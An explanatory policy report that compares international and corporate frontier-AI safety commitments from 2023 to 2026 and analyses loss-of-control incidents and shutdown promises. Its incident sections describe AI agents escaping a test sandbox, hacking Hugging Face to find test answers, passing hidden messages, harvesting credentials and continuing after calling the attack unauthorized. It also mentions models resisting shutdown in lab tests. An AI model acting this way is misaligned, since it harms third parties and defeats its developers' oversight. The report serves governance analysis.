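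The published frameworks differ a great deal. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's focused more on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination than on catastrophes. xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft preferred descriptions of capability because they are more flexible. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but it can be a poor measure of the danger. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that even the fuller frameworks of five leading companies had "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority to make decisions.

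Companies can also rewrite their frameworks if they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic has published nine versions of its own, five of them in 2026. The Seoul signatories allowed for revisions because the science was still developing, and a rule written in 2023 may make little sense for a 2026 model. But a company under commercial pressure can use the same freedom to loosen a rule just before it would apply. The Centre for the Governance of AI concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its analysis of Anthropic's major rewrite in February 2026, that honesty about constraints was better, on balance, than promises a company would not keep in practice. Publication at least lets outsiders compare the old and new versions and object.

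The Seoul design has influenced legislation more than the White House commitments have. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they set thresholds. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Legislators would have found it harder to turn the White House promise to "invest in" security into a rule that a court could apply.

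### Which design does the Paris Call follow?

The Paris Call is closer to the White House commitments than to the Seoul ones. It mostly lists practices for all frontier developers, such as disclosing capabilities and building shutdown mechanisms. It does not require any company to publish its own framework, has no deadline, and does not mention risk thresholds, which are central to the Seoul commitments.

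One passage in the version on Government.nl seems to be a weaker form of a Seoul commitment. In 2024 the companies promised to develop governance frameworks and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Developers are now only "committed to working on" such a structure, although it is also supposed to include independent oversight.

The planned common framework for evaluation and risk management could eventually improve on both earlier designs. If governments and companies agreed on shared thresholds, no developer could choose a lenient one. For now, the Seoul commitments, which have no expiry date, remain the more demanding text for companies that signed both. For the Paris Call, the table uses the Dutch list, which omits Sakana AI.

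| Texts signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| White House, Seoul and Paris Call | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House and Seoul | Amazon, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Nvidia |
| Seoul and Paris Call | Mistral AI |
| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| Seoul only | 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
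| Paris Call only | Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Synthesia |

Ten companies signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, but only four of them also signed the Paris Call. The four companies that signed only the Paris Call have not promised in any of these texts to publish a safety framework or to set a threshold at which they would stop.

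## How did safety leave the agenda in 2025 and return in 2026?

In 2025, governments stopped treating severe risks as the main subject of their AI summits. About sixty countries signed that year's Paris declaration, which mostly concerns access to AI, jobs and the environment. But lawmakers gave severe risks more attention that year, with the European Commission publishing its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July and California enacting SB 53 in September. Heads of government took up severe risks again in September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. The Call for Control, the White House accord of 2026 and the Paris Call all appeared between 21 September and 9 November.

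### The 2025 Paris declaration

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third in a series that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the EU discussed the dangers of frontier models. States, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. No company signed it, so it contains no promises from developers.

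The signatories listed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without a concentrated market
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability for people and the planet
- closer international cooperation on governance

"Safe" and "secure" are two of seven adjectives in the second priority. Further on, the signatories accepted that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted companies' voluntary commitments. They also promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity, but made no new promises on dangerous capabilities, frontier model testing or loss of control.

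The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Some observers suspected that Britain was following the United States, which Downing Street denied. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with its stated concern about national security.

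### The dispute over the summit's agenda

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to match a country of highly intelligent people perhaps as early as 2026 or 2027, and wanted governments to discuss the security risks with more urgency. Governments already had the evidence, because Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues had published the first edition of their safety report in January 2025, in time for the summit.

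The French organisers wanted a broader meeting. AI was already affecting jobs, electricity use and the balance of economic power, and a country with no frontier developer had little reason to attend a summit on the extreme risks of a few American and Chinese models. The broader agenda attracted more signatories than Bletchley had, including China. It also led a group of governments, foundations and companies to launch Current AI, with an initial $400 million to fund neglected work on AI in the public interest.

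Both sides had a point, since a summit can discuss jobs and biological weapons in the same two days. But the omission was more serious because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their safety frameworks by this summit. Governments could have used the declaration to record which companies had done so and to jointly assess the frameworks, but they only noted the commitments.

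The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in the same direction. Indian and foreign AI companies made two voluntary pledges there. The first was to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. The second was to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Neither deals with severe risks. The second has some bearing on safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, but the companies presented this pledge mainly as a way to make AI work better for people in developing countries.

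### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit at Evian, the programme included a working lunch with AI executives on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. The title mentioned safety again, alongside speed. Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) predicted that many participants at the lunch would worry about their dependence on American technology.

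They had a fresh reason, because the week before, the US government had barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic could comply only by suspending access for every customer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries needed to "build out and diversify". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told the Associated Press that the episode showed how vulnerable Europe and Canada would be if they lost access to advanced models.

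These governments worried more immediately about losing access to AI than about losing control of it. A government that fears being cut off will want its national champion to grow quickly, and may hesitate to impose strict tests on it. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, went to Evian to extend the company's "sovereign AI" partnerships to all the G7 nations. Sovereign AI means that a country owns its models, data and computing power.

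Still, the Paris Call's signatories later described the Evian meeting as part of their groundwork, and most of the smaller companies invited to the lunch signed the Call.

### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, alongside the UN General Assembly in New York. The leaders who signed it were much blunter than those in Paris the year before. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The version that the President of Finland published makes three demands, each addressed to a different audience.

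The first demand is that companies develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Companies would write these protocols themselves, so the "mandatory" testing would be self-imposed unless a government turned the demand into law.

Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

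The third and most ambitious demand is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". For example, such a body might call an urgent meeting if a company found that its model could copy itself to outside servers and evade attempts to stop it.

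Seven weeks later, the Paris Call adopted the common standards and shared incident reports but weakened the rest. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and a plan to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help replaces the proposed institution. These changes were probably needed to get companies to sign, whereas the leaders in September had made their demands without the companies' agreement.

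According to the Finnish list, 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Paris Call at launch. The list has 22 names because it includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps by counting Finland twice.

The signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom were not among them, and France joined only after the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France's absence was conspicuous among so many European countries, but cautioned that a missing signature did not amount to opposition. France's actions two days later support that caution.

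### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September the UN Security Council met at the request of France, which held the presidency that month, to discuss what AI meant for international peace and security. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why he had called in the heads of three companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part remotely.

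OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting because their models had caused the summer's incidents, and Hugging Face attended because it had been a victim. Barrot stressed that the incidents happened even though both developers had already promised to secure their models better. He also thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident. Both points are arguments against relying on companies' promises alone, but France's next major step was to seek more such promises. Barrot described the meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was irreversible.

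"Irreversible" is optimistic. The Council can impose obligations on states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, including the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The meeting's more realistic value was in making two chief executives answer for their companies' failures before governments that have no regulatory power over them.

### What the White House accord requires

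On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump, which he calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

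The text takes up a single page, with the signatures on another. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company has to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
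2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The design resembles the "three lines" model that many banks use, in which the staff who take risks also manage them, a separate team checks their work, and auditors check both. If an agent escapes from its test environment onto the internet, the company's monitoring, which is the first layer, should catch it. If the monitoring fails, the internal team or the outside auditor should already have noticed that it was unreliable, and the board committee should have insisted on a repair.

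The promise about hacking is surprisingly strict because it commits companies to a result, while most pledges commit them only to a process, such as carrying out a test. If another agent breaks into a third party's servers, its developer will have broken the accord, however careful the developer's procedures were. Mascellino linked the wording to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond their test environments.

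The first layer also applies during training, so unlike the red-teaming promise in the 2023 White House commitments, it covers unreleased models.

The accord is weaker on testing. None of the four layers includes a test a model must pass before release, or a risk threshold at which the company must stop. The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which doesn't establish whether they are good enough. For example, an auditor could confirm that a filter blocks every request on the company's list of dangerous topics without checking whether the list is complete. The companies also didn't promise to publish the auditors' findings or to build shutdown mechanisms.

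They did agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. These meetings could fill some of the gaps, although the companies would be setting their own standards.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump used the phrase "morally binding" without defining it. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him comparing the accord to a constitution and calling it "a form of protection". Courts normally enforce a constitution, but Duball reported that nobody had announced any means of enforcing the accord. "Morally binding" therefore seems to mean that a company that breaks its word will damage its reputation and perhaps its relations with the president.

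Trump said that he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the agreement, in addition to the committee of about ten people. But he was doubtful about outside inspection, even though the accord's third layer depends on roughly that. He told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex.

He also listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who use AI to do harm. Those agencies pursue criminals and foreign adversaries, and would have no obvious role if a signatory failed to hire an auditor.

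Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start. But Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete, with companies now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with both views, since its signatories allowed for later legislation but promised to carry out the steps regardless.

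Outside opinion was also divided. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) described the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents.

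The sceptics have the better argument on incentives, since none of the four layers slows a company down when a competitor is about to overtake it. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. All six had signed the Seoul commitments, under which they should already have had thresholds and people responsible for applying them. The duty to bring in an external auditor and report to an independent board committee is more clearly new.

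The administration still did not support regulation when Trump signed the accord. That day, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Basu reads the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

### Which companies signed in Washington and in Paris?

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord of 2026 and the Paris Call. The table's list of Paris signatories comes from Government.nl.

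| Texts signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| White House accord of 2026 only | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
| Paris Call only | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Synthesia |

The four companies that signed only in Washington are all American, but so are Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed in Paris. The difference may be that the Paris Call gives governments a larger role. Its signatories accept oversight by national authorities, while the accord's signatories mostly supervise themselves through auditors and directors they choose. Google or Meta might well prefer self-supervision, though neither has said so. That would not explain why Microsoft did not sign the accord.

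The two texts have different strengths. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised to bring in an external auditor, while the Paris text commits its signatories to independent evaluation only "where appropriate". But the four companies have not made the Paris promises to disclose known risks and build shutdown mechanisms. Anthropic and OpenAI have made all of these promises. Amazon, which signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, signed neither text in the autumn of 2026.

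### Which governments changed position?

| Government | 2025 Paris declaration | Call for Control, at launch | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | No (joined later) | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes |
| Bahrain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| China, India, South Korea | Yes | No | No |
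| United States | No | No | No |

A "no" in the last column is weak evidence of disagreement. Fifteen of the twenty countries that launched the Call for Control, including Australia, Germany and Singapore, are not on the Paris list, but the Paris Call came out of a small meeting in which these countries did not take part. The "no" for the United States is stronger evidence because its Treasury Secretary did take part.

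The United Kingdom changed its position most clearly. It refused to sign Macron's declaration in February 2025 but signed his Paris Call in November 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Stanciuc reported that Burnham had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, so he had a reason to be involved in any text that might lead to one.

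British policy may have changed less than the signatures suggest. In 2025 the government complained that the declaration did not adequately address national security. The Paris Call deals with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so that objection did not apply to it. The French position arguably changed more. Macron's 2025 summit gave severe risks a minor place, and 21 months later he hosted a meeting devoted to them.

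The United States has not joined either Paris text or the Call for Control, although it did endorse the governments' declaration in New Delhi. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Trump made clear afterwards that he did not want to cooperate much further because he believed the United States was ahead.

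## Is the concern with loss of control new?

The concern is at least three years old. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would test whether their models could copy themselves, and governments at Bletchley Park worried about "issues of control". The Paris Call goes further in that its signatories plan to evaluate the risk of loss of control together and treat failures of control as events that already happen and need reporting.

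### The wording from 2023 to 2026

Two government texts belong in the comparison alongside the pledges: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and a statement that ministers issued in Seoul a day after the companies made their commitments there, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

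| Text | Who agreed to it | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Companies | Capacity of models to "make copies of themselves" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Governments | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |
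| 2025 Paris declaration | Governments | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Governments | "human direction, oversight and control" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and companies | "loss of control" and "AI control incidents" |

The White House text lists self-replication as one of several abilities to test for, along with the ability to control physical systems. A company could keep this promise by telling a model to copy itself and recording whether it succeeded. That test would show whether the model can copy itself on request, but not whether it would do so unprompted. The companies did not mention alignment.

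The governments at Bletchley Park, including those of China and the United States, had already raised the concern. They distinguished intentional misuse from unintended "issues of control", and thought both arose partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. But "issues of control" is vague enough to cover anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to a catastrophe, and the governments only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for preventing such issues.

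In Seoul the companies were less specific than the ministers. The companies promised thresholds for "severe risks" without saying which risks they meant, so a framework that covered only weapons and cyberattacks would have met the commitment. The ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU listed ways a model might escape oversight: getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without permission. They also included a model's "propensity" to do these things, which the White House list had left out. Their wording is still more precise in some respects than the Paris Call's. China did not join the ministers' statement.

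The 2025 Paris declaration then omitted the subject. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, complained in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the organisers had played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI and had left no room in the programme for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

Others kept referring to control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal from September 2025, warned that "meaningful human control" would become harder to exert in the coming years. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in 2025, lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. Those four companies had therefore accepted the phrase more than a year before they signed the Paris Call.

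### The incidents of summer 2026

The best-documented incident began in a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. The company had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and it ran them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had escaped this environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They had also entered accounts on four other services.

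OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but they had found a way to leave each other messages and were dividing up the work. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading system would have accepted, but they carried on because they wrongly believed it would not be enough.

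In July, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. By August, it had found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is more worrying, because an agent trying only to answer one question has a reason to stop once it has the answer.

OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team repaired it without understanding how the agents had been using it. The tests resumed, and within days the agents had reached the internet again. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. According to *How OpenAI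 Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed later in July that its own models had breached three organisations. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for developers, builds imitation networks in which AI systems can act as hackers without hurting anyone. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that some of those networks turned out to be connected to the real internet. The two incidents may overlap, since Anthropic is one of the developers whose models Irregular tests.

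Booth reported that observers were calling the OpenAI incident the first real-world case of loss of control. In the strict sense it was not one, because OpenAI could still deactivate the model mainly responsible, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access to it. The immediate damage was limited, although the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face. But for more than a week OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside another company's systems, so it could not have stopped the attack during that time.

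### Loss of control as a subject of evaluation

The Paris signatories want their common evaluation framework to cover risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". At Bletchley Park, governments had linked control only to alignment. Adding autonomy is sensible, because an agent with no unusual goals can still do a lot of damage if it works for days with wide permissions and nobody checks on it.

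A common evaluation would have to cover a model's tendency to escape as well as its ability. Evaluators can measure ability by asking a model to copy itself or to get out of a closed environment. Tendency is harder to measure because they have to see what the model does without being asked, perhaps by giving it an impossible task in an environment it could escape. The agents in the OpenAI incident had plenty of ability, but the company was surprised by how far they would go to avoid giving up.

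Whether agents escape also depends on how well the developer's own systems are secured. The same agents might have stayed inside a better-protected network, and even a weaker model might have escaped if the protection had been worse. A framework that only compares models would miss this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, lists both "loss-of-control risk assessment" and "secure evaluation infrastructure" as priorities. The incident is a good reason to treat them as one problem, because the agents escaped from the test meant to measure how dangerous they were.

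For now the wording only makes loss of control a shared subject. The signatories have not agreed on a test for it or on what a developer must do if a model does badly on one. Still, a government that signed can now ask a company for its results on loss of control, and the company can't easily say the topic is outside the agreement.

### What counts as an "AI control incident"?

The second reference is in the passage on reporting, where the text on Government.nl mentions "serious cyber and AI control incidents" alongside other early signals of serious harm. The signatories do not define this term or loss of control.

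Cyber incidents and control incidents overlap only partly. When a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a bank, that is a cyber incident, but the AI is under someone's control throughout. An agent that hides its work from the developer's monitoring but never accesses another computer has caused a control incident without a cyberattack. The attack on Hugging Face was both. Without a separate term for control incidents, a company could decide that it had nothing to report as long as no outsider's systems were affected.

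The missing definition matters most in borderline cases. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair faulty software inside a closed test network. The agent finds an unintended way onto the internet, downloads a free repair tool from a public website, and finishes the job. It doesn't break into any other system or harm anyone, and an engineer who notices the gap closes it within an hour. Without a definition, it is unclear whether the company has an AI control incident to report.

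- If the term means loss of control in the strict sense, no. The developer was back in control within an hour of noticing.
- If it means an event that causes serious harm, no. There was no harm.
- If it means that an agent crossed a limit its developer had set, yes.

The word "serious" does not settle the matter, and it is unclear whether it covers control incidents or only cyber ones. The company could also report the event as an early signal of serious harm, but it would have to decide for itself whether the signal was "material".

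Suppose one company uses the broadest meaning and reports forty such cases in a year, while a competitor uses the strictest and reports none. The competitor would look safer, although it may simply be less candid, and the first company would soon have a reason to narrow its definition.

The example is close to what happened at OpenAI in May. Agents reached the internet without permission, and as far as the company has disclosed, they had not yet attacked anyone. OpenAI would have had nothing to report until July under either of the narrow meanings. Under the broad one, it could have sent an alert weeks before the attack, and writing it might have made its own managers take the problem seriously.

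A broad definition also has drawbacks. Agents often try shortcuts that their developers did not intend, and thousands of reports about trivial ones would make the few important ones hard to find. One workable compromise would be to require a quick alert whenever an agent reaches an outside system without permission, and only a periodic count of lesser cases.

Irregular's open networks pose a different problem. A model that attacks a target in an imitation network is doing what its testers asked. If the network is connected to the internet by mistake, the victim certainly suffers a cyber incident, but the failure of control is arguably the testers'. The case would fall under a definition based on whether anyone authorised the result, but not under one based on the agent's disobedience.

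Legislators have run into the same problem. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to report a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, and a loss-of-control scenario. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the duty applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face started in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have required it to report the attack, even though the bill's sponsors cited the attack as a reason for the law. The draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which probably explains the gap.

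### Why did the wording change?

The incidents are the most obvious reason. The leaders behind the Call for Control alluded to them in the text that Finland's president published. Two days later, according to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, heads of AI companies warned the UN Security Council that increasingly powerful systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control.

The technology had also changed. In 2023 people mostly used frontier models to answer questions, and self-replication was something to test for in a laboratory. By 2026 agents were working for long periods on real computer networks. A promise to test only for self-replication would not have covered most of what went wrong that summer, because the agents did not need to copy themselves to break into other organisations' systems.

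"Control" is also a convenient word for a diplomatic text. Governments that disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction can still agree that a company should know what its agents are doing. The companies may like the word because "AI control incident" suggests that the AI was the cause, whereas "security failure" would put more of the blame on the developer. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's own account, in which its agents misbehaved and its staff missed the warnings.

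### Is the risk still speculative?

Many people who work on AI policy have long regarded loss of control as a distraction from the harm that AI already does. They argue that governments have limited time, and that work on runaway agents leaves less of it for jobs, discrimination and the power of a few large companies. According to an analysis published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on electronic commerce, the 2025 Paris declaration moved attention from long-term risks to short-term ones such as employment and consumer protection.

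The incidents have not persuaded every sceptic. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, emphasised that nobody had told OpenAI's models not to hack a company. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counted about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents over four and a half days, but argued that these "do not make a rogue AI". He distinguishes what the models did from what the systems around them allowed.

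Dubach's distinction is useful, but Kervin's point is weaker than when her article appeared in early August. OpenAI has since published extracts from the agents' written reasoning, in which one described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on. A clearer instruction might have helped, but it would not have been enough for an agent that had already recognised the problem.

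Those who take the risk seriously reply that control over AI is already a problem, as well as a future one. Hugging Face had to defend itself against agents that no human had sent. In October, 225 researchers demanded immediate changes and warned that future incidents would do far more damage to critical infrastructure (AFP, *IA*, 2026). Nate Soares, who has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, said the attack on Hugging Face was a warning not to make models any smarter (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026).

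The evidence falls short of Soares's conclusion. It shows that agents can escape from a test, cooperate without permission and attack a third party, but not that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down. Still, a government can want reports of escapes without believing in the worst case. Stanciuc reported that President Macron spoke in November 2026 of "real risks to our collective security".

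The complaint that concern with loss of control distracts from other problems has held up better than the complaint that it is speculative. The Paris Call does not mention bias, privacy or jobs. Its signatories could reasonably answer that one short declaration cannot cover everything, and that many countries already have laws on discrimination and privacy but almost no laws on AI agents that escape from a laboratory.

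## What does the promise to shut models down require?

In the Paris Call's most direct response to the escapes of summer 2026, frontier developers promise to build the means to stop their own models. None of the earlier texts contains such a promise. But the signatories did not agree on when anyone should use those means, so a developer can keep the promise without ever stopping a model.

### The wording of the clause

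In the English text on Government.nl, developers commit to implement "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The commitment extends to training and internal use. It is firm by the standards of the Paris Call because it has no qualifier such as "where appropriate", which weakens the preceding sentence on independent evaluation.

In engineering, a "fail-safe" device is one that goes into a safe state when something breaks. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, for example, so they come on by themselves if a hose bursts. A fail-safe AI agent would stop working if its monitoring software crashed, even before an engineer noticed.

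That would be a demanding standard, and the signatories probably had something looser in mind. The examples they give in brackets are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", all of which a person could order manually. "Restrictions" is an odd example, since a model that has only lost its internet access is still running. A company could argue that the ability to impose such limits is enough to keep the promise.

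Even a true fail-safe does nothing if the monitoring is working but misses the problem, as OpenAI's monitoring did for days during the attack on Hugging Face.

Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) says in French that companies commit "à pouvoir mettre en pause ou arrêter les modèles qu'elles contrôlent" (to be able to pause or stop the models they control). This is a journalist's paraphrase, so the English wording is the better guide to the promise. The verb *pouvoir* makes it plainer than the English does that the promise concerns an ability. The French also refers to models that companies control, whereas the English refers to operations. Mistral AI does not control the copies of its open-weight models that other people have downloaded. It might owe nothing for those models under the French wording, but under the English it would still need a way to stop its own servers from running them.

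The words "internal use" may be the most important in the clause, because a promise that covered only products would miss unreleased models. *Anthropic et OpenAI font face à un problème* describes fears among employees of the two companies that their most advanced unreleased models will never be safe enough to sell. It draws on a report that cites more than twenty people close to the internal debates, who said that researchers had not yet found a reliable technical way to control the models, although some insiders thought the problem could be solved.

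### What developers did not promise

The signatories of the Paris Call promised a way to shut models down, but they named no event after which a developer must use it, such as an escape, a failed test or a government request. Stanciuc also pointed out that the companies had not agreed on any shared risk limits.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving out a trigger. A very sensitive one would interrupt services that people depend on, perhaps several times a month, and staff would soon look for ways around it, while a very insensitive one would give false reassurance. But without a trigger, a company's managers have to decide whether to stop in the middle of an incident, when stopping is most expensive and they know least about what has happened.

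The signatories did not give anyone else the decision either. Technomedia asked who could make a developer postpone a launch if an independent test revealed a danger, and under the Paris Call nobody could. Nine governments signed it, but they gained no right to order a shutdown. Even the bill that Anthropic drafted for the US Congress would let the government block a model's release or use in limited cases, according to *Le projet de loi sur la sécurité de l'IA proposé par Anthropic*.

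Developers also don't have to show that their shutdown mechanisms work. A drill could show how long it takes to stop every copy of a model, whether anything keeps running afterwards, and whether the engineer on duty overnight has the authority to act. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September that legislators might have to make emergency stops for AI compulsory, and that third parties might need to be able to check them. *Les législateurs pourraient devoir imposer des arrêts d'urgence de l'IA* quotes him as saying that the industry was playing with fire. Two months later Anthropic signed the Paris Call, which asks for emergency stops without asking for third-party checks.

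In laboratory tests, some models have resisted being shut down, so a drill should confirm that the shutdown mechanism works without the model's cooperation. Cutting off the servers is better than telling an agent to stop, because the agent might ignore the instruction.

The phrase "within their control" excludes downloaded weights. It also excludes an agent that has copied itself to servers belonging to someone else, which is the case in which a shutdown would matter most. No company could honestly promise much more, since it cannot switch off a machine it cannot reach. The mechanism is therefore useful only early on, because a company that takes a week to notice an escape may have nothing left that it can switch off.

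### What does stopping a model involve?

A model is a file of numbers that can run in many places at once, so "shutting it down" means different things in different settings.

| Setting | Who can decide | What they must cut off | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer | The computing job, and any tools the model uses while it practises | Saved copies of the model |
| Internal agents | The developer | Access to the model, passwords, network connections | Programs that the agents have already started |
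| Service for customers | The developer, or a government with legal power over it | Access through apps and other companies' software | The developer's own use of the model |
| Downloaded weights | Each person who holds a copy | The official download page and the developer's own servers | Every other copy |

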